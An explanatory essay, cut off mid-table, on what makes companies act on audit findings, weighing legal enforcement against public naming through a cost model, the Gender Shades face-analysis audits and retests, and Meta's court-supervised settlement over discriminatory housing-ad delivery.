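# Legal Enforcement or Public Naming: What Makes Companies Act on Audit Findings

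## How an audit finding turns into a repair

An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against a stated standard, by someone other than the people who run it. Accountants audit company books, safety inspectors audit factories, and researchers audit hiring software, face recognition and chatbots. The auditor reports the findings, but usually only the audited company can repair the faults, and repairs cost money. The company therefore needs a reason to pay for them.

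*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which concerns audits of the software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence, defines an audit to include consequences for the audited organisation, or at least a duty to act. This fairly describes what audits are for, but many fall short of it. According to *AI auditing* (2024), a survey of the field, auditors rarely demand concrete systemic change when they report their findings. Sometimes a repair follows anyway. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of labelled pictures for training AI, withdrew it after an audit, and Microsoft discontinued a dataset of celebrity faces after a Financial Times investigation. It therefore seems better to define an audit by the examination alone and to treat what follows as an open question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this view. It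 treats auditing as a complement to regulation and adds that auditing needs standards that companies have strong incentives to meet.

Remediation is whatever the audited body changes in response to a finding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes how this could work inside an AI company. Each finding is assigned to a part of the company and has a deadline. When the people responsible think they have fixed the fault, they notify the auditors, who return to check only that fault. Any restrictions the audit imposed stay in place until the auditors verify the fix. The strictest form of follow-up is a retest, in which someone repeats the original measurement after the company says it has made changes.

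Two pressures can push a company to fix a problem found in an audit. Enforcement backing is a legal consequence that an authority or court can impose if nobody acts on the finding. Reputational pressure is the loss of customers, staff, investors or political goodwill that a company expects when a finding is published with its name attached.

Fines are the most familiar kind of enforcement backing, but three others matter as much:

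- A settlement is an agreement that ends a legal dispute in exchange for promised changes or payments. DoorDash, for example, paid $2.5 million to end a class action over misleading tipping practices, a case that Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, include in their study of AI incidents.
- A consent decree is a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. The usual American example is a city police department that has promised reforms under a federal court's supervision, an arrangement that the City of Minneapolis' *Consent decree explained* sets out for residents.
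- A licence condition is a requirement that a company must meet to keep its permission to operate or sell. The American paper mills that Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied had permits that limited the pollutants in their waste water.

An ordinary settlement and a consent decree can contain the same promises, but they are enforced differently. Under *Civil Settlement Agreements and Consent Decrees Involving State and Local Governmental Entities* (2023), the US Department of Justice's guidance to its own lawyers, the government must file a new lawsuit for breach of contract if an out-of-court agreement is broken, but can go straight back to the judge and ask for a finding of contempt if a decree is broken. Either kind of agreement may also provide for an outside compliance reviewer, called a monitor in American courts, who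 checks whether the audited body is keeping its terms.

### When repair is the cheaper option

Take a company that weighs only cost. Let C be the cost of the repair, p the chance of a sanction if the company leaves the fault alone, F the size of that sanction, and R the reputational loss it expects. The company repairs when

C < pF + R

The pF term, the chance of a penalty times its size, comes from the economic approach to law enforcement that starts with *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968.

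Suppose a repair costs $10 million, the sanction for not making it is $50 million and the expected reputational loss is $4 million. If the chance of a sanction is 0.1, the company's expected loss from not making the repair is 5 + 4 = $9 million, so it doesn't make the repair. If the chance is 0.2, the expected loss is 10 + 4 = $14 million, so it does. The tipping point is a chance of 0.12. With no enforcement at all, the expected reputational loss would have to exceed $10 million for the company to make the repair.

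Of the losses that follow an audit finding, only those that a repair would prevent give the company a reason to make it. If customers leave on the day the report appears and will not come back whatever the company does, losing them hurts the company but gives it no reason to fix the problem.

A large F adds little pressure when p is close to zero. A billion-dollar penalty with a one-in-a-thousand chance adds only $1 million. European data protection law comes close to this. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. But the privacy campaign group noyb, which brings many complaints under the law and wants more fines, calculated from official statistics that only 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in one. Its *Data Protection Day* (2025) reports rates from 0.03% in the Netherlands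 to 6.84% in Slovakia. The law firm CMS (2026) puts the average fine at about €2.28 million, though a few enormous fines raise that average. Multiplying the two gives an expected fine of roughly €30,000 per case. This estimate is crude, because the figures come from different counts and a large company with a serious fault is surely more likely to be fined than the average case, but it suggests why the maximum penalty is a poor guide to the pressure a company feels.

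Announcing a fine is also not enough, because the company may not pay it. Several European authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, which has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) includes Clearview among 43 disputes over AI systems. For a company in Clearview's position, p has to be the chance that it will actually bear the penalty.

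Pi and colleagues also found that institutions compare the cost of complying with the cost of resisting, which the simple rule leaves out. In the example with p at 0.2, if $500,000 of legal work would cut the chance of a sanction back to 0.1, the expected cost of fighting is $0.5 million + $9 million = $9.5 million. That is slightly less than the cost of the repair, so the company fights. Repair costs also vary. Pi and colleagues describe four disputes that ended within the year they began, including the one over the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. In all four, the harm was plain and the institution had a cheap alternative available.

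R and F are not independent either, because the press reports sanctions. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, measured the reputational loss that followed sanctions by British financial regulators between 2001 and January 2011. During that period, the authorities kept investigations secret until they announced the misconduct and the penalty together, so the economists could measure the fall in a company's market value around a single announcement. They subtracted the fine and any compensation and treated the rest as reputational loss, which averaged nearly nine times the fine.

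In the worked example, suppose a sanction would add $30 million of reputational loss to the $4 million from the audit report. At p = 0.1, the pressure is then 5 + 3 + 4 = $12 million, which is enough to justify the cost of a repair that was not worthwhile before.

However, Armour and colleagues found the reputational loss only where the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. When the victims were third parties who did not trade with the firm, share prices did not react. The size of the fine made no difference to the reputational loss, so an authority cannot count on a bigger fine to increase it. In a summary for VoxEU, the same economists conclude that legal penalties should be much greater where third parties bear the harm. In terms of the rule, R is close to zero in those cases, so nearly all the pressure to act must come from pF.

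The rule also treats the company as a single decision-maker with one budget. noyb's *DPO survey* (2024) questioned more than 1,000 data protection professionals in European companies, and 46% said that sales and marketing staff pressed them to limit compliance. The person who knows about the fault may not decide what cost C the company can afford.

### Effects on the company and on everyone else

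Specific deterrence is the effect of a penalty or public exposure on the organisation that suffered it, and general deterrence is the effect on others who want to avoid the same. The terms come from the study of punishment, but Johnson (2017), in *Regulation by Shaming*, also applies them to publicity. A press release about one unsafe workplace may change that workplace and may also frighten neighbouring employers.

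In noyb's survey of privacy professionals, 67.4% said that a fine on their own company would move its decision makers towards compliance, 61.5% said the same of fines on other organisations, and 52% said it of another company's loss of reputation. The survey recorded opinions about influence and did not measure conduct. But if the small gap between the first two figures is roughly right, a study that follows only the fined company misses a good part of the fine's effect, and p in the rule depends partly on what managers have seen happen to others.

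### Four grades of evidence

Claims that an audit "worked" can rest on very different things. From weakest to strongest, the evidence may be:

1. An announcement. The company says it has fixed the fault or will look into it. Figma's chief executive launched an internal review of an AI feature after suspicions that it copied existing designs, and according to Xiao and colleagues the company never fully disclosed what the review found.
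2. A changed product. Something in the system is observably different, or the company has withdrawn it. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety issues in AI models that developers then addressed before release. A change can still miss the fault, or cure it only in the examples that the auditors happened to use.
3. An outside retest. Someone independent repeats the measurement and the fault is gone or smaller. This is much better evidence, though a company that knows the test can tune its product to pass it, and an AI system may change again within weeks.
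4. A lasting benefit to those affected. The people whom the fault harmed are better off, and stay so.

The last two steps can take a very long time. In Idaho, people whose care budgets depended on a state formula sued over cuts and in 2017 won an order to replace it. Pi and colleagues found that the state had still not fully implemented the replacement fourteen years into the dispute, even though the plaintiffs had won almost everything on paper.

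Xiao and colleagues give a rough idea of how common the lower grades are. They used a language model to classify the aftermath of 1,060 AI incidents in a public repository, and checked a sample by hand. The party responsible made a public statement in 51% of the incidents. Design changes followed in 10.6%, and somebody discontinued the product or feature in 4.4%. Compensation, which benefits those affected but not always lastingly, followed in 6.1%. The repository relies mainly on news reports, so it will have missed unpublicized repairs, and most of the incidents did not begin with a formal audit. None of the study's ten categories of response covers retesting, so it doesn't measure how often anyone went back to check.

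### Why the two pressures are hard to separate

Legal action often follows publicity. After the journalist Ko Narin exposed deepfake pornography in South Korean schools, there was a public outcry and then a government investigation of the messaging service Telegram. Any change Telegram made after that had at least two possible causes. Legal action can also come first. Discussing the nearly 700 lawsuits over Yelp's filtering of reviews, *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) points out that filing a case creates publicity whether or not the plaintiff wins.

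Companies also act before a court rules. Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, introduced age verification while lawsuits over harm to teenagers were pending, although no court had ordered it to. A researcher who recorded "no sanction" would credit the change to bad press, but the company may have been responding to the likely judgment. Johnson points out that a press release about a violation can also make managers think an inspection is more likely, so publicity alone may work partly through the threat of enforcement.

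Surveys conflict on whether fines or reputation does more to make companies comply with the GDPR. The professionals in noyb's survey ranked fines above reputation. The Law Society of Ireland's *Reputation-risk fear propels GDPR compliance bid* covers an annual survey of businesses in Ireland in which reputational risk ranked first and fear of fines second.

Comparisons give better evidence of what makes a company act. One kind follows a single company under both pressures in turn. Meta's advertising system, for example, drew critical press reports before it came under a court-supervised settlement. The weakness of this method is that a repair may have become cheaper by the time the court acts. The other kind compares similar organizations under different pressures, such as the face analysis companies named in the Gender Shades audit and competitors outside it, but the organizations may differ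 in other ways. Pi and colleagues contrast Clearview's unpaid fines with a copyright case against the AI company Anthropic, which ended in a settlement with compensation. Both disputes had well-documented harms and active campaigners, and they attribute the different outcomes to enforcement authority, which only the copyright plaintiffs could call on. That probably explains most of the difference, but Clearview's whole business rests on the face data in dispute, so a repair would also have cost it far more.

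## Face analysis companies named in the Gender Shades audit

In 2017 IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii all sold software that guessed whether the face in a photograph was a man's or a woman's. All three products made far more mistakes on women with dark skin than on anyone else. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured the difference and named the companies. The auditors had no legal power over the companies, but each company released a new version with a much smaller gap within 190 days of getting the results. This is probably the best evidence from AI audits that publicity alone can get companies to fix their products, because someone independent tested the products again.

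### The test and the advance notice

The companies offered gender classification through APIs, which let a developer send in a photograph and get back the label "male" or "female". The auditors could use the APIs like any other developer, so they didn't need the companies' permission or access to the software's inner workings.

The Gender Shades audit needed new photographs because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of the subjects in two existing test sets. A product could score well on those sets while failing on almost all darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the auditors classed the first three types as lighter and the last three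 as darker. Women made up 44.6% of the new set, and darker-skinned people made up 46.4%.

The auditors ran the test in April and May 2017. Overall error rates ran from 6.3% to 12.1%, which sounds tolerable, but the breakdown by group was much worse. These are the percentages of faces that each product got wrong (Face++ is Megvii's product):

| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
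|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

For darker-skinned women, IBM's product was not much more accurate than a coin toss, which would have an error rate of about 50%. The auditors also looked at the South African portraits separately, in case poor photographs from the African parliaments explained this. Those portraits were good and showed people with a wide range of skin types. On them, Microsoft's product was wrong for 23.8% of darker-skinned women and made no other mistakes.

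On 19 December 2017, the auditors sent the paper to the three companies with the company names removed. They were following a custom from computer security, where researchers tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public, to give the maker time to fix it. The New York Times wrote about the study on 9 February 2018, and two weeks later the auditors presented it at a conference and named the companies.

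IBM replied to the notice on the day it arrived, according to AI News, and released its new version 66 days later. It must therefore have started work before the findings were public. In December, IBM faced the prospect of bad publicity, and advance notice gave it a chance to limit the damage, because a company with a repair ready could have it reported alongside the fault. The auditors showed IBM's updated results when they launched the study.

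### The retest of August 2018

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the measurement on 21 August 2018 with the same photographs. By then, Microsoft had released a new version 189 days after the notice, and Megvii had done so one day later. The retest added Amazon's Rekognition and the product of Kairos, a small face recognition firm. The table shows the gap in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups that each product served worst and best.

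| Product | Named in February 2018 | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.37 |

Every company's product still had its highest error rate on darker-skinned women, but that rate had fallen the most at the three named companies, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while both classified every lighter-skinned man correctly.

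IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini's retest found 16.97%. IBM announced a nearly tenfold cut in error, which The Mercury News (2018) repeated. That claim is about equal to the drop from the original 34.7% to IBM's 3.46%, but the retest showed that the error rate had only roughly halved.

The two figures differ because IBM counted only the answers to which its software gave a confidence score above 99%, while the auditors counted every answer. In the 2017 test, the confidence scores for lighter-skinned people were nearly all close to 100%, but those for darker-skinned women ranged down to about 75%. IBM's rule therefore excluded many of the answers on which its product was most likely to be wrong.

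Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software analyzes 100 darker-skinned women. It classifies 60 with high confidence and gets 2 wrong, then classifies the other 40 with lower confidence and gets 15 wrong. IBM's method gives an error rate of 2/60, or 3.3%, while the auditors' method gives 17/100, or 17%. A customer who discards low-confidence answers would see the lower rate but would have no answer for 40 of the 100 women. Without the retest, the public record would have contained only IBM's number.

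### Did the naming cause the repairs?

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited because nobody had tested their products on these photographs in 2017, so nobody knows how much, if at all, they had improved by August 2018. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge this, but point out that both companies' results looked more like the named companies' old results than their new ones. That is suggestive, but it isn't experimental evidence, because there were only five companies and two had no baseline.

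Amazon's later results offer something closer to a before-and-after comparison, because the retest measured its product in August 2018 and named the company in January 2019. In October 2019, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai, which no public audit had covered, on photographs of 80 celebrities. The gap in gender classification was 0.50 points for Amazon, 0.25 for Microsoft and 19.10 for Clarifai. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu, Albiero and colleagues, 2021) reused the parliamentary portraits and found that Amazon's product misclassified 3.3% of darker-skinned women, down from 31.37% in August 2018.

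Amazon had a large gap before anyone named it and a small one afterwards, while Clarifai, still unnamed, had a large gap in late 2019. The pattern could still be a coincidence.

Clarifai may have had less data or fewer engineers than Amazon. But the same pattern has appeared twice, first with the three companies named in 2018 and then with Amazon, which is stronger evidence that naming has an effect than the original comparison alone.

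The companies may also have trained their products on the test portraits. The auditors had not given the portraits to anyone by the time of the retest, but the photographs came from public websites and the paper explained how to rebuild the set. IBM had made its own version by early 2018. Qiu and colleagues warn that by 2021 the portraits may in effect have become training material, so they also used a large collection of police-style mugshots. On these, Amazon's product got 7.1% of African-American women and 0.5% of white men wrong, while Microsoft's got 3.7% and 0.2% wrong. Both did better on these unfamiliar photographs than a classifier that the researchers had built without the portraits, which got 17.2% of the African-American women wrong. Amazon's error rate was higher for African-American women in the mugshots than for darker-skinned women in the portraits, while Microsoft's was slightly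 lower (3.7% against 4.1%).

The improvement also may not have fully lasted. Microsoft's gap on the portraits was 6.6 points in the 2021 study, up from 1.52 in 2018, and its software now performed worst on darker-skinned men. Some of this change may come from differences in how the two studies handled photographs for which the software gave no answer.

A bigger reservation is that the repair was cheap and improved the product. Statements from IBM and Microsoft suggest that they mostly added more varied training photographs. Overall error on the portraits fell by 5.7 points at Microsoft, 7.7 at IBM and 8.3 at Megvii, and customers pay for accuracy in such software. In the simple rule, C was small and partly paid for itself, so even a modest reputational loss would have been enough to justify the repair. The case is weak evidence about how a company would respond to a fault that would cost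 it a large share of its revenue to fix.

IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographs' licences allowed reuse, but as Raji and colleagues point out, neither the people who uploaded them nor the people in them had agreed to their use in a face recognition dataset.

Finally, the audit named three rivals at once. Raji and Buolamwini argue that this creates competitive pressure that an audit of one company lacks, because when one company repairs its product, the others look worse until they follow. A buyer could compare the error rates and switch supplier. Public scorecards of AI developers rely on the same rivalry. This explanation is plausible, and the one-day interval between Microsoft's release and Megvii's fits it, but no one has compared companies named together with similar companies named alone. Public naming and rivalry may each have contributed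 to the companies' response.

### Repairs that stop at the tested task

The celebrity test covered other tasks besides gender. When the systems guessed a person's age to within eight years, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 29.47 points for Microsoft and 29.10 for Amazon, and darker-skinned women again came last. Raji and colleagues conclude that public audits may push companies to fix only the tasks they cover. Age is a harder task than gender, so a larger gap is not surprising in itself, but both companies still had very large age gaps after nearly eliminating their gender gaps.

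*My Kind of Woman* (2024) reports that accuracy also differed by perceived attractiveness, which Gender Shades did not test. Amazon's gender labels were right for 100% of women rated attractive and 88.96% of women rated unattractive.

Face recognition, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person, is more serious for the people affected than gender classification, because police use it to look for suspects and a mistake can lead to an arrest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 recognition algorithms in 2019 and found that, depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. Better gender labels would not necessarily have helped, since Qiu and colleagues found that a pair of photographs was less likely to produce a false match when the software had got the gender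 wrong in one of them.

No study has followed what happened to darker-skinned women after the companies repaired their products. The outside retests establish that the products changed, which is much more than most audits can show, but not that anyone's life improved. Raji and colleagues also doubt that gender classification is worth perfecting, since it can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as designed.

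### The limits on sales to police

Amazon resisted the criticism that followed and kept selling Rekognition to police. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through the software, which matched 28 of them to criminal mugshots. Amazon disputed the test (Fortune, 2020). According to Privacy SOS, some 70 organisations, hundreds of thousands of petitioners, shareholders and Amazon's own employees also wanted the company to stop selling the technology to police. A shareholders' letter cited Gender Shades.

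Later tests show that Amazon repaired Rekognition's gender gap during this period, and the company released a new version after the January 2019 results. Yet Amazon never conceded that Rekognition was racially biased, according to TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*. The company was willing to improve the product under public pressure, but not to give up a group of customers.

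On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it would stop selling face recognition. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its product. Microsoft said that it would not let police use its product until a federal law regulated the technology.

The timing suggests that the protests prompted the companies to act. Amazon resisted almost two years of audits and petitions, then gave way within days of mass demonstrations. It gave no specific reason, but SiliconANGLE (2020) judged that Floyd's death was the likely one. The prospect of legislation also mattered. IBM praised a police reform bill in its letter, and Amazon said it hoped a year would give Congress time to write rules. By promising a pause, a company could hope to influence a law that might otherwise have been stricter.

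The audits probably still contributed to the 2020 limits. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) found that many organisations cited Gender Shades when they suspended the sale or use of face recognition. The audit gave campaigners a well-known reason to object, and the protests made the campaigners harder to ignore. But the 2020 limits are much weaker evidence that publishing an audit makes companies act than the 2018 repairs, which came soon after the notice and addressed the exact fault it described. The limits may also have cost little in sales, since the only police customers SiliconANGLE could point to were in Florida and Oregon.

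In May 2021 Amazon extended its halt on police use of its facial recognition software until further notice, as Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reported, and in 2024 its executives said the halt was still in force. Computer Weekly notes that under Amazon's terms, the halt covers only face comparison by police in criminal investigations. When a government disclosure showed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon said nothing in the disclosure indicated a violation. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, a former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the service to police in the United Kingdom, which the company denies.

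The limit does not cover military use. Leaked documents indicate that an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 for analysis with Rekognition. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* adds that the documents do not establish that the software determined any particular arrest. Amazon's cloud division replied that it cannot see what customers do with its services. If that is true, Amazon would also find it hard to check whether police customers follow its terms, and no outside reviewer checks this.

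Congress has not passed the federal law, so Microsoft's condition remains unmet. On 25 September 2026, members of Congress reintroduced a moratorium bill that would bar federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and tie some grants to matching state bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Police have continued to use face recognition, and the ACLU filed two lawsuits over wrongful arrests in 2026 alone.

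### How often published audits lead to change

Gender Shades is famous partly because it worked, so it is a poor guide to the average audit. The broadest survey, *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with the work of journalists, campaigners, law firms and governments. Only some of the audits led to the changes their authors wanted. In academia, the most visible changes tended to follow audits that publicly named a target and drew in the press, activists or regulators. Journalists' audits had the most impact overall. The survey gives no success rate, since the effects of academic audits are often unclear and may take years to appear. Deborah Raji, who ran the 2018 retest, co-wrote the survey, so its praise for Gender Shades is not entirely independent.

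In a less encouraging case from the same survey, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired a consultancy to audit its product but set the scope itself. It announced changes, including an end to face analysis, only after a privacy group filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against particular algorithms and found that the owners had abandoned 24 of them, mostly by choice. That 60% is not a success rate, because the researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, and many of the campaigns did not begin with an audit. Abandonment through courts and regulators took much longer, often years. This doesn't show that legal pressure is weaker, because owners who are willing to give way do so early, which leaves the stubborn ones for the courts. Some of the voluntary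 cases also involved official pressure. Oregon dropped a child welfare tool two weeks after a critical news story, but a US senator had contacted the department in between.

Better records of company responses would help show how often companies act on audit findings. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, began tagging official responses for this purpose, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that it had recorded very few. Some successes are missing from the record as well as failures. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that most audits happen inside companies, which may correct a fault before release without mentioning it.

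## Meta's advertising system, from press reports to a court-supervised settlement

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, lets advertisers choose who sees their ads. American law forbids housing discrimination, so a landlord may not advertise flats only to white people. In October 2016, the investigative news organisation ProPublica showed that Facebook allowed something very close to this. Its reporters bought an ad aimed at people looking for a home and excluded users whom Facebook had sorted into African-American, Asian-American and Hispanic "affinity" groups. Facebook approved the ad within 15 minutes.

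Facebook soon promised a tool that would detect ads for housing, jobs and credit and disable ethnic targeting for them. In February 2017, it announced that the tool was in place. That November, ProPublica repeated its test with dozens of rental housing ads that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every ad, nearly all within minutes, and blamed a technical failure.

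The companies in the Gender Shades audit repaired their products after similar exposure, but Facebook probably had less reason to. The repairs made those companies' products better, while blocking targeting options removed something Facebook's advertisers paid for. ProPublica had also not named a rival that might repair its system first. Facebook's own explanation may be true too, but a company under more pressure would probably have checked that its new tool worked before a reporter did.

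### Two agreements about what advertisers could choose

The attorney general of Washington State investigated Facebook after the first ProPublica report. His staff placed 20 test ads that excluded ethnic minorities, and Facebook approved them all. In July 2018, the company signed a legally binding agreement to stop advertisers from using race, religion and other protected traits to exclude people from ads for housing, jobs, credit or insurance. It made the change nationwide.

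In March 2019, Facebook settled lawsuits brought by the National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights groups. Under the settlement, anyone advertising housing, jobs or credit had to use a separate portal, where they could not target by age, gender or postcode.

The 2019 settlement also affected a tool called Lookalike Audiences. An advertiser uploads a list of existing customers, and the tool finds other users who resemble them. If the customers are mostly white men, the new audience may well be too. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced it with Special Ad Audiences, which did not use traits such as gender and age. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) recount in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that researchers later audited both tools and found that demographic bias had persisted. This is probably because a person's other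 activity on Facebook reveals a good deal about their gender and age, so the new tool could reproduce the pattern without using either.

Neither agreement corrected how Facebook itself chose who saw an ad. After an advertiser defines an audience, Facebook's software decides which members see the ad, partly by predicting who will click. Academic auditors ran pairs of ads with identical targeting and found that the software still skewed delivery by gender and race. A landlord's ad could therefore go mainly to white users even if the landlord excluded nobody.

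By 2019, legal agreements had removed options that publicity alone had not. But each agreement covered only particular features, and the skew persisted in those it did not cover.

### The 2022 settlement and its formula

The federal housing department investigated Facebook, charged it with discrimination and referred the case to the Justice Department. The government filed its complaint on 21 June 2022, and a judge approved a settlement six days later, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, which Reuters (2022) reported was the highest penalty the law allowed.

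That sum was trivial for a company of Meta's size and cannot explain what Meta did next. The settlement also required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing and to build a system to correct its ad delivery. If the government judged the system inadequate, it could end the settlement and take Meta to trial. In the simple rule from the first section, F was mostly the harm to Meta from losing that trial or defying a court order, and the fine was the smallest part.

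Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did. The settlement defines the comparison in terms of impressions, where one impression is one display of an ad to one user.

- The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days.
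- A group's eligible share, e, is its share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days.
- A group's delivered share, d, is its share of the impressions of the ad in question.

The variance of an ad is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two shares, taken over all the groups:

V = ½ × Σ |e − d|

Suppose men make up 48% of the eligible audience and women 52%, but men receive 36% of the ad's impressions and women 64%. Each group's share differs by 12 points, so V = ½ × (12 + 12) = 12%. The formula halves the sum because every impression one group gains is one another group loses. V is therefore the share of impressions Meta would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience, here 12 in every 100.

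Meta calculates variance separately for gender and race. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from their surnames and postcodes, sorting users into African American, Hispanic, white and other.

The correction works through the auction that decides which ad a user sees. Meta scores each competing ad by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adding a score for the ad's quality. The advertiser normally sets only a total budget, and Meta chooses the bid for each user. While an ad is running, the VRS periodically measures the ad's variance and raises or lowers the bids so that more impressions go to the group receiving too few. Advertisers don't see the adjustments or their cost.

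In January 2023, Meta and the government agreed on coverage targets, the percentages of housing ads whose variance had to be at or below 10% or 5%. Meta did not have to correct every ad. The table shows the targets beside the results for May to August 2024, the latest period covered by the reports on the Justice Department's case page.

| Variance limit | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
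|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). The value of this finding depends on what Guidehouse was able to check.

### What the reviewer could check

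Guidehouse, a consultancy, was the settlement's compliance reviewer. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department consented. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse a file with one entry per housing ad, giving the eligible and delivered impressions for each group and Meta's variance figure. Guidehouse recalculated the variances and the coverage. For May to August 2024, its coverage figures differed from Meta's by 0.0% on all eight measures.

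That agreement shows that Meta did its calculations correctly. It is little evidence that the underlying data was right, because Guidehouse checked Meta's totals against totals that Meta had supplied. Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it made up a dataset representing ten days of housing ads to see how Meta's method behaved. It ran no test ads. As Imana and colleagues point out, it also received no cost information, so it could not have detected whether the correction made housing ads more expensive.

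The reviews found faults. In its June 2024 report, Guidehouse noted that Meta had left some housing ads out of the calculation because their advertisers had also labelled them as credit or employment ads. A software fault had also made samples of the eligible audience smaller than Meta requested, until Meta replaced the component in January 2024. Guidehouse estimated the largest effect such problems could have had and concluded that Meta would still have met its targets. But the margins were thin. For race at the 10% limit, coverage of ads with at least 300 impressions was 81.4% against a target of 80.1%.

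The government was formally entitled to more than the aggregate data Guidehouse used to verify compliance. When the Justice Department announced the targets, it said that Meta must make available any information needed for verification and that the court would settle disputes over what Meta had to provide. Nobody outside Meta had measured whether the VRS changed who saw real ads.

### An outside test with 36 pairs of ads

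Imana and colleagues supplied that measurement. They had no special access and bought ads as any customer can. They ran each ad twice, once with the label "housing", which switches the VRS on, and once without it. Meta may reject a housing ad that lacks the label, so they used ads for other things. The six ads were for golf, two universities, an insurance product, a financial product and a hair product whose ad they expected to go mostly to Black women.

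They built audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and gender, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Meta tells advertisers where the people who saw an ad were, but not their race. The researchers therefore arranged the audiences so that location revealed race. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and averaged about 1,500 impressions. Six ads, two traits (race and gender) and three repeats made 36 pairs.

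Without the VRS, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 race pairs. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender was much less of a problem, since variance was under 5% in 15 of the 18 gender pairs even without the VRS.

For race, the researchers could not see the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them as the average delivery of the VRS ads, 42% Black and 58% white. Because the VRS ads were measured against their own average, they were bound to look fairly good. The ads without the VRS looked worse, however, whereas they would have looked just as good if the system had no effect. The test therefore shows that the VRS pulls very different ads towards a common mix of people, but the researchers had to assume that this mix is the one the settlement required.

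The correction also raised costs for landlords and other advertisers. Ads with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. These figures describe the same effect, since a $20 budget that reaches 900 people instead of 1,000 costs 2.2 cents per person instead of 2. Advertisers bore this cost because Meta still collected the full budget. In terms of the simple rule, Meta had passed part of the repair cost C to its customers, which made compliance cheaper for the company.

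The researchers also tried another correction, which split an ad's budget between demographic groups. In their tests, it reached more people in every group than the VRS did and cost the advertiser less.

### One ad under three labels

The settlement covered only the housing label. Meta had also voluntarily extended the VRS to credit and employment ads, without agreed targets or a reviewer. This allows an unusually direct comparison, because the company, the period and the advertised product are the same and only the legal backing differs.

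Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad under each label, three times per category, on three different audiences. These were the shares of the ad's impressions that went to Black users:

| Label on the ad | Is Meta legally bound to meet targets? | Share going to Black users |
|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | No | 60–65% |
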